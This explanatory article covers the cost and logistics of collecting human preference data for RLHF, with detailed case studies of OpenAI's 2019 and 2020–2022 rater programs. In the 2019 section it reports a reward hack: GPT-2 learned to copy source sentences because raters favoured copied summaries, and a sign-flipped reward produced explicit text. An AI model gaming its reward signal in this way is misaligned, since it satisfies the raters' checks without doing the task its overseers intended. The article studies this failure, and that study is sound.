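# The operational cost of collecting human preference data at production scale

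## What preference data is and what it costs to collect

Human preference data consists of people's judgments about which of two or more answers from a language model is better. Each judgment is called a preference comparison, and the people who make these comparisons, mostly for pay, are called raters. Developers use the data late in training, when a model already writes fluent text but often gives answers that people find wrong or unhelpful.

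Developers rely on comparisons because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The survey also notes that people find it much easier to give feedback on behaviour than to demonstrate it.

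Research on training methods usually starts from a finished set of comparisons between answers. To produce that set, someone has to find raters, tell them what "better" means, check their work and deliver the results while they are still useful. This costs money, takes weeks and requires raters who can tell which answer is better. Any of these requirements can rule out an otherwise promising training method.

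### From one comparison to a trained model

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) includes an example in its labelling instructions in which a user asks for five tasks that would help keep a room neat. The first answer suggests making the beds, organizing the closet, dusting and tidying drawers, but also shooting a hole in the walls. The second begins with putting clean clothes away. If a rater picks the second, the stored record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It shows that this rater preferred the second answer to the first, but not that the second answer is good.

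A lab can use the record to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, where x is the prompt, a the chosen answer, b the rejected one and r the score:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater would choose a over b. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

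Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting version. Much of the method's economic appeal is that the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human ratings.

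Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model, so it does not reduce the cost of labeling. It keeps the loss above but replaces the score r(x, y) of an answer y with β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that sets how close π must stay to π₀. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. DPO needs less computing than reinforcement learning and is easier to get working, and several evaluations found that it performs only slightly worse.

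### Why comparisons go stale

Raters compare answers from a particular version of a model, and training then changes the model. If the early version wrote short answers and raters tended to prefer the longer of the two, training would lengthen the answers until they were longer than any that a rater saw. The reward model would still score them, but it would be extrapolating from shorter answers.

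*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states this formally. If the reward model cannot reproduce human judgment exactly, which is a safe assumption, the reward model that best fits answers from the first version of the language model is generally not the one that best fits answers from a later version. Even unlimited labels on the old answers would not fix this, and training may never produce the language model that people would like most.

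The usual remedy is on-policy data, which compares answers from the model in training or a recent version of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends repeated rounds of collection for this reason. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also concludes that labels on answers closer to the current model's output can reduce the mismatch, but it derives no rule for how many labels to buy.

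When preference data is on-policy, labs also bear the cost of turnaround time, which is the interval between sampling the answers and having usable labels on them. A lab can wait for the labels and leave researchers and hardware underused, or keep training while its model moves away from the answers the raters are reading. Kaufmann and colleagues confine their survey to methods in which training does not stop for human feedback, which they regard as key to making RLHF practical.

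It is still unclear how much on-policy data helps. Lambert describes the need for it as important but poorly documented. For DPO, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found that a model's own answers were not always the most effective training data, and concluded that the mismatch between the data and the model might not be the main factor. Two open model families from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, offer similar evidence. According to Lambert, their developers took the chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than where the answers came from. But this evidence comes from synthetic pairs and DPO-style training, so it may reveal little about reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers and the reward model has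 to score them all.

### The stages of collection

Collecting preference data starts with recruiting raters, sometimes thousands of them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. (A vendor recruits and manages raters and sells their work.) Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed software engineering experience, and raters of other languages needed fluency. The released dataset has 40,476 comparisons with three to five judgments each, an average of roughly 19 to 32 judgments per rater. The cost of finding and training each rater was therefore spread over only a few dozen judgments.

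The buyer also has to write guidelines explaining to raters what makes one answer better than another. NVIDIA's guidelines begin by listing tasks to skip, such as those that contain someone's personal details, ask for medical advice, or depend on events after July 2024. For each remaining task, raters score both answers on five scales. They justify each helpfulness score in two to ten sentences, then mark their preference on a six-step scale and explain it briefly. They may use a search engine but not an AI model. Most of this writing isn't used in the pairwise loss, but a checker can use it to review the ratings.

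The form of the question affects the result. Bansal and colleagues asked some raters to score single answers from 1 to 7 and others to compare pairs of the same answers. When they converted the scores into comparisons, the two sets of judgments disagreed in 58% of cases. Part of that gap is ordinary disagreement between people, since different people did the two tasks, but a buyer still cannot assume that scores and comparisons are interchangeable.

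Careful buyers run a trial before paying for large-scale collection. Raters for NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset in 2023 took a training course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, tested candidates during recruitment by having them score sample answers for factual correctness, safety and language quality. A trial also tests the guidelines, since a rule that competent people read in different ways may itself be at fault.

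Labelling needs software that shows raters the answers and records their choices. *PLLuM* used one platform for single questions and another for live conversations of four to ten turns. Live conversations also require running models that can reply while the rater waits.

Quality checks continue throughout collection. A buyer can insert gold questions, whose answers it already knows, or have someone review a sample. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of story writing, had reviewers examine a random sample after every 50 groups of stories. *TRACER* (2026), which concerns simulated users, had one dedicated quality reviewer for ten annotators. NVIDIA relied partly on redundancy and discarded some judgments that raters had already spent time making. It kept the three judgments that agreed most on each comparison, dropped the comparison if even those three lay far apart, and left ties out of reward model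 training.

The last step is delivery, which vendors typically make in weekly batches. Lambert warns that the training code and evaluations must be ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise the buyer learns too late what to correct, and the data ages in storage.

### Measuring agreement

Most comparisons have no answer key, so buyers judge quality largely by whether raters agree. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. With two options, raters who choose at random would agree about 50% of the time.

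That baseline shifts when raters favour one option, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons. Both choose answer A in 40 cases and both choose B in 35, so they agree in 75%. The first rater chose A 55 times in all and the second 50 times. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50% of cases. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

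Two careless raters who each click the answer on the left 90 times out of 100 would agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree in 84% of cases, their kappa is only 0.11. Their labels are close to worthless, even though they agree more often than the first pair.

Published agreement figures need the same care. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between one rater and the majority of three others. Raters could also answer "equal", and a comparison where only one side did so counted as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three options would score about 56% under this rule, so 62.7% is a modest result. Wang and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones, but they computed it after removing outlying judgments and contested comparisons. It therefore describes the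 data they released and does not show how often their raters originally agreed.

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Paying for more labels on such a pair of answers gives a better estimate of how many people prefer each one, but it doesn't remove the disagreement.

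### The cost of a usable comparison

A simple formula connects these stages to a budget:

cost per usable comparison = hours per comparison × hourly pay × labels per comparison × (1 + checking share) × vendor multiple ÷ share accepted

The number of labels per comparison is how many people judge the same pair. The checking share is the time spent checking divided by the time spent labelling. The vendor multiple is what the buyer pays divided by what the workers receive, and it equals 1 for a lab that employs its own raters. The share accepted is the fraction of comparisons that pass checking.

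For example, a rater who earns $30 an hour and spends 5 minutes on a comparison is paid $2.50 for it. With one label per comparison, checking adds 20%, bringing the cost to $3.00, and the vendor charges 1.5 times that, or $4.50. If 80% of comparisons are accepted, each accepted one costs $4.50 divided by 0.8, or about $5.63, which is more than twice the rater's wage for the judgment.

A set of 100,000 usable comparisons then costs $562,500. Raters must label 125,000 pairs to produce that many, and labelling and checking together take 12,500 hours. Fifty people working 30 hours a week need a little over 8 weeks to do both. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

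| Illustrative case | Cost each | Cost of 100,000 | Hours | Weeks for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | $5.63 | $562,500 | 12,500 | 8.3 |
| Pay of $15 an hour | $2.81 | $281,250 | 12,500 | 8.3 |
| Half of comparisons accepted | $9.00 | $900,000 | 20,000 | 13.3 |
| Three labels per comparison | $16.88 | $1,687,500 | 37,500 | 25 |

Cheaper labour reduces the cost of labelling but not the time it takes. Collecting three labels per comparison instead of one triples both. A lab can finish sooner by hiring more people, but the formula leaves out the cost of recruiting and training them. It also leaves out labelling software and researchers' time.

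Preference data can also go stale over this timetable. If the lab in the base example samples all its answers on the first day, the last labels will be for answers from a model that is eight weeks old. The lab can instead sample a new batch from the latest model each week, enough for about 12,000 usable comparisons. This keeps the data fresh if the lab can finish labelling, checking and retraining within each weekly cycle.

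Five minutes is probably too low an estimate for tasks like those in NVIDIA's dataset, where the conversation before the final answers averages 2,638 characters and each of the two answers averages 1,695. A rater therefore reads about 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes before any fact-checking or writing.

Other projects report much lower prices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of open reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, with each pair taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If the most expensive pairs took five minutes, $0.70 corresponds to $8.40 an hour. The *TRACER* annotators earned a similar rate of 50 yuan, or roughly $7, an hour. A budget based on the *Skywork-Reward-V2* figures should also account for the unpaid labelling by some of the authors and the team's use of language models to check answers in advance.

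The cheap labels were also slow to collect. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. Even at the full five minutes each, 3,000 annotations take only 250 hours, or about 13 hours a week for each of 19 people. The annotators either worked part-time or spent much of their week on something other than labelling. Anyone who estimated the project's length by dividing total labelling time by the number of annotators would have expected it to finish much sooner.

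### Academic budgets and unpublished ones

Bansal and colleagues paid $1,000 for 6,000 human feedback labels. Four people compared each of 500 pairs of answers, and four people scored each of the 1,000 answers in those pairs. Human judgments of the finished models cost another $1,000. The 26 feedback raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned $18 an hour. If the $1,000 for feedback labels all went to wages, it paid for about 56 hours of work, or one label every 33 seconds. That pace is plausible because the answers averaged about 50 words.

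That budget was enough to study how people judge answers, but the researchers considered the human labels too few to train on and too costly to expand. They trained their reward models on judgments by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, instead. At the price they had paid per label, four human labels on each of the 46,500 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo compared would have cost $31,000. *StoryAlign* had a larger budget than this study, about $10,000, which included building and maintaining the labelling platform. Lambert describes costs of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars for collecting training data for deployed models.

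Outsiders can rarely check such figures against a leading lab's financial records. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, directly or through vendors. But Lambert considers collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it, and that nobody outside the labs knows what mix of human and AI judgments the latest models use. The best-documented large efforts are therefore older ones, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described between 2019 and 2023.

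## OpenAI, 2019: collecting labels while the model trains

In 2019 OpenAI paid raters to judge a model's new answers while it was still learning from earlier judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit. By the end of the project the researchers had decided not to collect judgments during training again.

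The approach came from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared clips of one or two seconds while training continued. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Collecting new comparisons during training also stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The 2019 project was a harder test of the same design because summaries take much longer to judge than two-second clips.

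### How the system worked

Each request to the vendor, Scale AI, contained a prompt and four answers, and a rater picked the best one. Offering four answers instead of two gets more out of the time a rater spends reading the prompt. The reward model's loss extends the pairwise version, with y_b as the chosen answer and the sum running over all four:

loss = −log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σ exp r(x, y_i) )

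If all four answers have the same score, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. With two answers, the formula reduces to the pairwise loss.

In an earlier version, raters gave scores from 1 to 10. Good raters often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing model. When most scores fell on a few values such as 7 and 8, careless raters could also use a simple strategy to get past the quality filter.

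In the online setting, labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning all ran together. Training lasted two million episodes, in each of which the model wrote one answer and received a score. A schedule set how many labels the system needed before episode n:

labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before reinforcement learning starts, and N is the final total. OpenAI collected labels fastest at the beginning, when the model was changing from its original form. With N₀ = 10,000 and N = 60,000, for instance, a run needs 47,500 labels by its midpoint. OpenAI trained the reward model once at the start and then 19 more times, each time on all the labels so far.

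Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. To prevent this, the system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post announcing the work, reports that a label typically took about 30 minutes to arrive.

These two figures give a rough estimate of the workforce. A queue of 1,000 requests that each take 30 minutes yields 2,000 labels an hour, or 60,000 in 30 hours. A Reddit post and four summaries could run to about 600 words, which takes nearly two and a half minutes to read. At that speed, 2,000 labels an hour would require about 80 people working at all hours, and all 60,000 would take 2,400 hours of work. A team of ten working 30 hours a week could collect the same labels in two months, but that would be too slow if the model were training at the same time.

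### How many labels each task needed

The style tasks needed few labels. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for positive text and 86% for descriptive text, according to a majority of three raters. Using 20,000 labels instead made almost no difference. Neither did online collection: the online and offline models, each trained on 5,000 labels, came out roughly even. (In the offline setting, raters saw only answers from the original GPT-2.)

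These totals understate the human work because they exclude the questions Scale used to test its raters and the labels it discarded from raters who performed poorly. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short run this extra work can easily exceed the work of producing the training labels.

For summaries, OpenAI trained online models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, and an offline model on 60,000. Raters preferred the 60,000-label online model's summaries to the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The online model also scored about three ROUGE points higher on news articles. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one.

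The researchers warn that this ROUGE gap might be "largely noise", because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human raters was too expensive. The human comparisons need similar caution. Each covered 1,024 articles or posts, which keeps the sampling error below two percentage points but doesn't account for differences between training runs. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Since doubling the labels can appear to make a model worse, the 64% win for online collection is weak evidence.

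Online collection makes this problem expensive to fix. A lab can train many models on one offline dataset, but repeating an online run produces different answers, which need new labels.

The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of offline collection, time for careful labelling. The researchers expected online collection to be crucial, so they had Scale collect even the offline labels under the same fast turnaround. They therefore compared online and offline labels of similar quality. Slower, better offline labels might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

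### How well the raters agreed

The researchers had five different raters answer each query in a 5% subset to measure agreement. Two of the paper's authors also labeled the same 100 queries from this subset, all with options generated by the original GPT-2. With four options per query, random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair of people | Positive style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
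| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper attributes the 38% and 46% to pairs of authors and raters. The table here follows the more detailed appendix.)

Even the authors, who had designed the tasks, disagreed in almost four cases out of ten. Some of the four answers were very similar, and a summary could be accurate but miss the main point, or capture the main point but be inaccurate. Agreement corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 for the authors, but only 0.17 for raters on style and 0.28 on summaries. The style tasks worked well despite the lower figure, so noisy labels alone don't explain what went wrong with the summaries.

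Low agreement among raters made it hard to identify bad ones. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters. When several of them agreed on a question, Scale could use it as a gold question to test its freelancers. It mixed gold questions with real work and removed freelancers who did poorly on them. But the gold questions contained outputs from the original GPT-2. As training changed the model, its new outputs stopped resembling the ones in the gold questions, so an attentive freelancer could have learned to recognize which questions were tests.

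### How the model learned to copy

The original GPT-2 wrote poor summaries. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset, and only six in each were accurate. Sentences the model copied from the source, however, were usually true. The instructions told raters to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, and didn't mention copying. A conscientious rater would therefore often have picked the summary that copied.

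Hurried raters had another reason to pick a summary that copied from the source, because copied sentences are easy to spot, while checking a paraphrase means comparing its meaning with the source. OpenAI describes the resulting shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

The reward model learned from these choices to give copied text high scores, and reinforcement learning then made the model copy more often. Because labels were collected during training, the next labeling requests contained more copied sentences, and raters more often had to choose between two copied passages. By the end of training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

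The raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, finding that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. The raters also slightly preferred copies of the source's first three sentences, which required no training, choosing them over the trained model's summaries for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

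Copying made the summaries more accurate. Of the 30 summaries checked in each dataset, 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. A model trained first on human-written summaries and then on rater judgments copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Raters preferred the copying model by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. They may well have been right, but their preference for the copying model over accurate human summaries is much harder to defend.

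Fast collection made the shortcut harder to notice in time, although raters could have used it just as easily on an offline dataset. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize it because online collection had made quality control more difficult. The agreement figures for Reddit summaries may have been a warning sign, because raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as they would if many of them followed a rule that the researchers did not. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, and the researchers calculated the figures only after collection had ended.

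### Why OpenAI proposed batches

The researchers name three problems with online collection. The first was software complexity. Labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning formed one distributed system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), an open training framework, now provides some of this software. It supports human annotation during training and limits how long the system waits for an answer.

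Collecting labels during training also made debugging harder, because researchers could not easily change one part, such as the reward model, while keeping everything else fixed. To find a fault, they often had to switch a run to offline mode, then switch back.

Quality control was the third difficulty, and better software would not have solved it. Scale had to rework its usual checks to return labels within about half an hour. By the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Often no one noticed a drop in quality until a training run was over, or well after.

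In another incident, a code change reversed the sign of the reward and of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent text that was always sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run.

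OpenAI proposed collecting data in batches to address the three problems. A lab gathers labels on the current model's answers, trains a reward model on them, and keeps the reward model fixed during reinforcement learning. It then samples answers from the improved model and starts again. Raters and checkers can take days over each batch, and researchers can work on one component at a time. The reward model can still train on all earlier labels, since human data is too expensive for the total to become large. The drawback is that the model's answers drift away from the labelled ones during each round. Anthropic collected data in repeated rounds in 2022, as did Meta for Llama 2 in 2023.

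### What "online" means in recent work

No lab appears to have reported fully online training of a language model with paid raters since 2019. The nearest claim comes from a vendor, the start-up Rapidata. Its head, Jason Corkill, told VentureBeat that a few clients, whom he did not name, request human judgments directly from a running training job. Users of apps such as Duolingo provide the judgments, spending a few seconds on a question instead of watching an advertisement. A few seconds may be enough to choose between two images, but it is not enough to check a summary against its source.

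Researchers still use the word "online" in several senses. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in the old sense, in which people judge new outputs in real time. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) uses "iterative online RLHF" to mean rounds of labelling and retraining, and gives Claude and Llama as examples. OpenAI called this approach batched collection in 2019.

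Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also work in rounds, updating the reward model with new expert feedback before training continues. Their expert is a stronger language model standing in for a person. This substitution is reasonable for studying how much feedback a method needs, but we can learn little from it about how long people would take to provide that feedback.

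Elsewhere, "online" describes only how the answers are generated, and no new human judgments are collected. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call training online if the latest version of the model generates every answer. A fixed reward model or an automatic checker scores the answers. With DPO, updating the model that generates answers once every ten training steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, and both worked much better than using answers generated before training. Using answers from a slightly outdated model therefore seems harmless, but the experiment did not test delays in human labels.

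Cursor, which makes a code editor, gets its judgments from customers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the strongest recent argument for returning to the 2019 design. The researchers update both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. Their best method also selects pairs of answers for which the reward model's prediction is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000, a tenfold reduction that would save enough on labeling to pay for a good deal of engineering.

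But those choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It can return choices immediately and won't switch to a new shortcut halfway through a run. Collecting 20,000 choices in groups of 64 takes about 313 updates. If human labels took 30 minutes per group, as they typically did for OpenAI, the waiting alone would take six and a half days, or six years if a vendor delivered one group a week.

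## OpenAI, 2020–2022: a small team of trained raters

OpenAI switched to collecting data in batches for its next summarization project and worked much more closely with its raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening sentences of a news article already produces a summary that is hard to beat.

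OpenAI then used a similar approach for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team hired about 40 contractors. The summarization team was probably a similar size, since the summarization paper thanks 36 contractors by name.

### How raters learned the task

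The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted guidelines for a larger group. The guidelines list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The researchers gave no formula for trading one quality against another, and told raters they would learn this through practice and feedback.

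OpenAI recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits first completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the recruits who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers. It paid them by the hour, so raters did not earn more by rushing.

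Before reading a post, raters read its summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. Raters then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The extra writing slowed them down but made it harder to choose a summary by looking for copied sentences, the shortcut that had spoiled the 2019 project.

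Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared answers as a crude measure of quality and showed raters where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves to check how often each rater agreed with them. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher on a video call. OpenAI kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

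Raters who stay for months may gradually change their standards. To detect this, OpenAI included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from a model trained only on human-written examples and one by the person who wrote the post. If raters began to prefer one source more often, their standards had probably shifted. The preference rate stayed roughly constant. With 500 such comparisons in a batch, the check would measure the rate to within about four percentage points, so it could miss a small shift. It could also miss a new habit that affected only how raters judged the outputs of later models. The check added little cost because the reward model could also train on these labels.

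OpenAI trained four rounds of reward models on cumulative totals of about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 labels. Fewer than a quarter of the final labels involved a summary from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so most of the data was not on-policy. The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample and say a simpler approach would probably have worked.

Raters preferred the final model's summaries to those by the original posters about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. It is hard to say how much of this success came from better labelling, because the models were also much larger than in the 2019 project (up to 6.7 billion parameters) and the researchers had changed the training algorithm.

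### What agreement near 75% allows

Even after this training, people disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons.

| Who judged the same comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A rater and a researcher, on summaries from one model | 77% |
| Two researchers, on summaries from the same model | 73% |
| A rater and a researcher, estimate for all training data | 73% |
| Two raters, on the training data | 72% |
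| Two InstructGPT raters | 73% |

The first two figures have standard errors of two and four points, so the gap between them could easily be chance. The raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In 2019, raters had fallen far short of that.

Agreement depended heavily on how hard the comparison was. When both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning, even researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. They agreed in about 80% of the easiest cases, and in about 95% of the cases they had discussed. One hard comparison involved two summaries of a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary gives the gist but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first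 and three chose the second.

A lab therefore can't require raters to agree with researchers 90% of the time, because the researchers would fail the same test. It also can't fairly compare raters who received comparisons of different difficulty. The shared pool helps, but an agreement rate near 75% takes a long time to measure accurately.

If a good rater agrees with researchers 73% of the time and a weak one 65%, a lab that dismisses anyone who scores below 69% would misjudge either rater about one time in five after 100 shared comparisons, and about one time in 25 after 400. But if only 10–20% of a rater's work is shared, reaching 400 shared comparisons takes 2,000 to 4,000 in total. The summarization project collected about 65,000 labels, or roughly 1,800 for each of the 36 named contractors, so a typical rater would not have reached 400 before the project ended. Talking through individual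 disagreements can identify a misunderstanding much sooner.

Such discussions can also show that the raters were right. As in 2019, raters of news summaries preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. This time the researchers examined 143 of these judgments, including 20 in which raters strongly preferred the opening sentences. In those 20 cases, 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that their raters' judgments were generally sound.

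### Three votes or three comparisons

Several raters can judge the same comparison and vote. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons with enough shared labels, a single rater agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the majority vote of three raters agreed 77% of the time.

That gain is smaller than simple probability would suggest. If each rater matches the researcher with probability 0.72 and their errors are independent, the majority matches when all three do or when exactly two do:

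0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.373 + 0.435 = 0.81

The observed 77% is four points lower. One likely reason is that raters make mistakes on the same comparisons. For example, raters who each match the researcher 90% of the time on the easier half of the comparisons and 54% on the harder half still average 72%. Voting would raise their agreement to 97% on the easier half but only 56% on the harder half, for an average of 77%. Voting would also help less if raters shared a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries.

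The researchers' own labels are noisy too. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, researchers choose it 84% of the time and raters 82%, and their errors are independent. Two researchers would then agree 73% of the time, and a rater and a researcher 72%, close to the published figures. Taking the majority vote of three raters would raise accuracy from 82% to 91%, but would raise agreement with a researcher only from 72% to 78%, because the researcher is often wrong when the two disagree.

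Either explanation could account for the whole gap, and the published figures can't separate them. The distinction matters to a buyer because voting corrects random mistakes much better than it corrects shared ones.

OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison anyway, to get as many comparisons as possible from its raters' time. At the rates above, 300 judgments can produce either 300 comparisons with one label each, of which about 216 match the researchers' choices, or 100 comparisons with three labels each, of which about 77 match. The larger set covers three times as many posts and summaries. It also has a higher share of errors, but a reward model can average out random errors across many similar examples.

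Collecting more comparisons has diminishing returns. Each doubling of their number raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so tripling the number would add a little under two points.

Meta later tested the one-label approach directly, for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each pair of answers. Meta trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, another on every label, including conflicting ones, and a third on one randomly chosen label per pair. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred answer on two test sets.

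| Training labels | Test pairs with unanimous labels | Test pairs with one random label |
|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All three labels | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

Single labels worked as well for training as unanimous ones, which cost three times as much to collect. Single labels were much worse for testing, because noise hid most of the four-point improvement. A lab can therefore save money by collecting one label per training example, but should pay for several per example in its smaller evaluation set. Nie and colleagues caution that they studied how engaging an answer was, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

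OpenAI had also compared reward models using only labels that raters gave with enough confidence that researchers would be expected to agree with them 80% of the time. But filtering the training data the same way made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but they still helped. Leaving out raters with lower agreement didn't improve the model either.

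That result probably depends on the earlier screening. A rater who is right 65% of the time still adds information, but one who clicks at random adds only noise, and one who follows a shortcut can mislead the model however much data the lab collects. OpenAI had tried to remove the last two kinds of rater through training and dismissals before it tested any filters.

### InstructGPT's team of 40

InstructGPT's raters had a much broader job. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and ranged from requests for stories and advertisements to questions about code. Some prompts were sensitive or offensive. The same team wrote example answers, ranked answers from different models, and did most of the final evaluations.

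OpenAI again recruited through Upwork and Scale, and this time added a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared their flags with their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
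- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but used their judgment to make the final choice. They included the fourth because they wanted a team that could recognize offence to many different groups, but the law prevented them from hiring by demographic characteristics.

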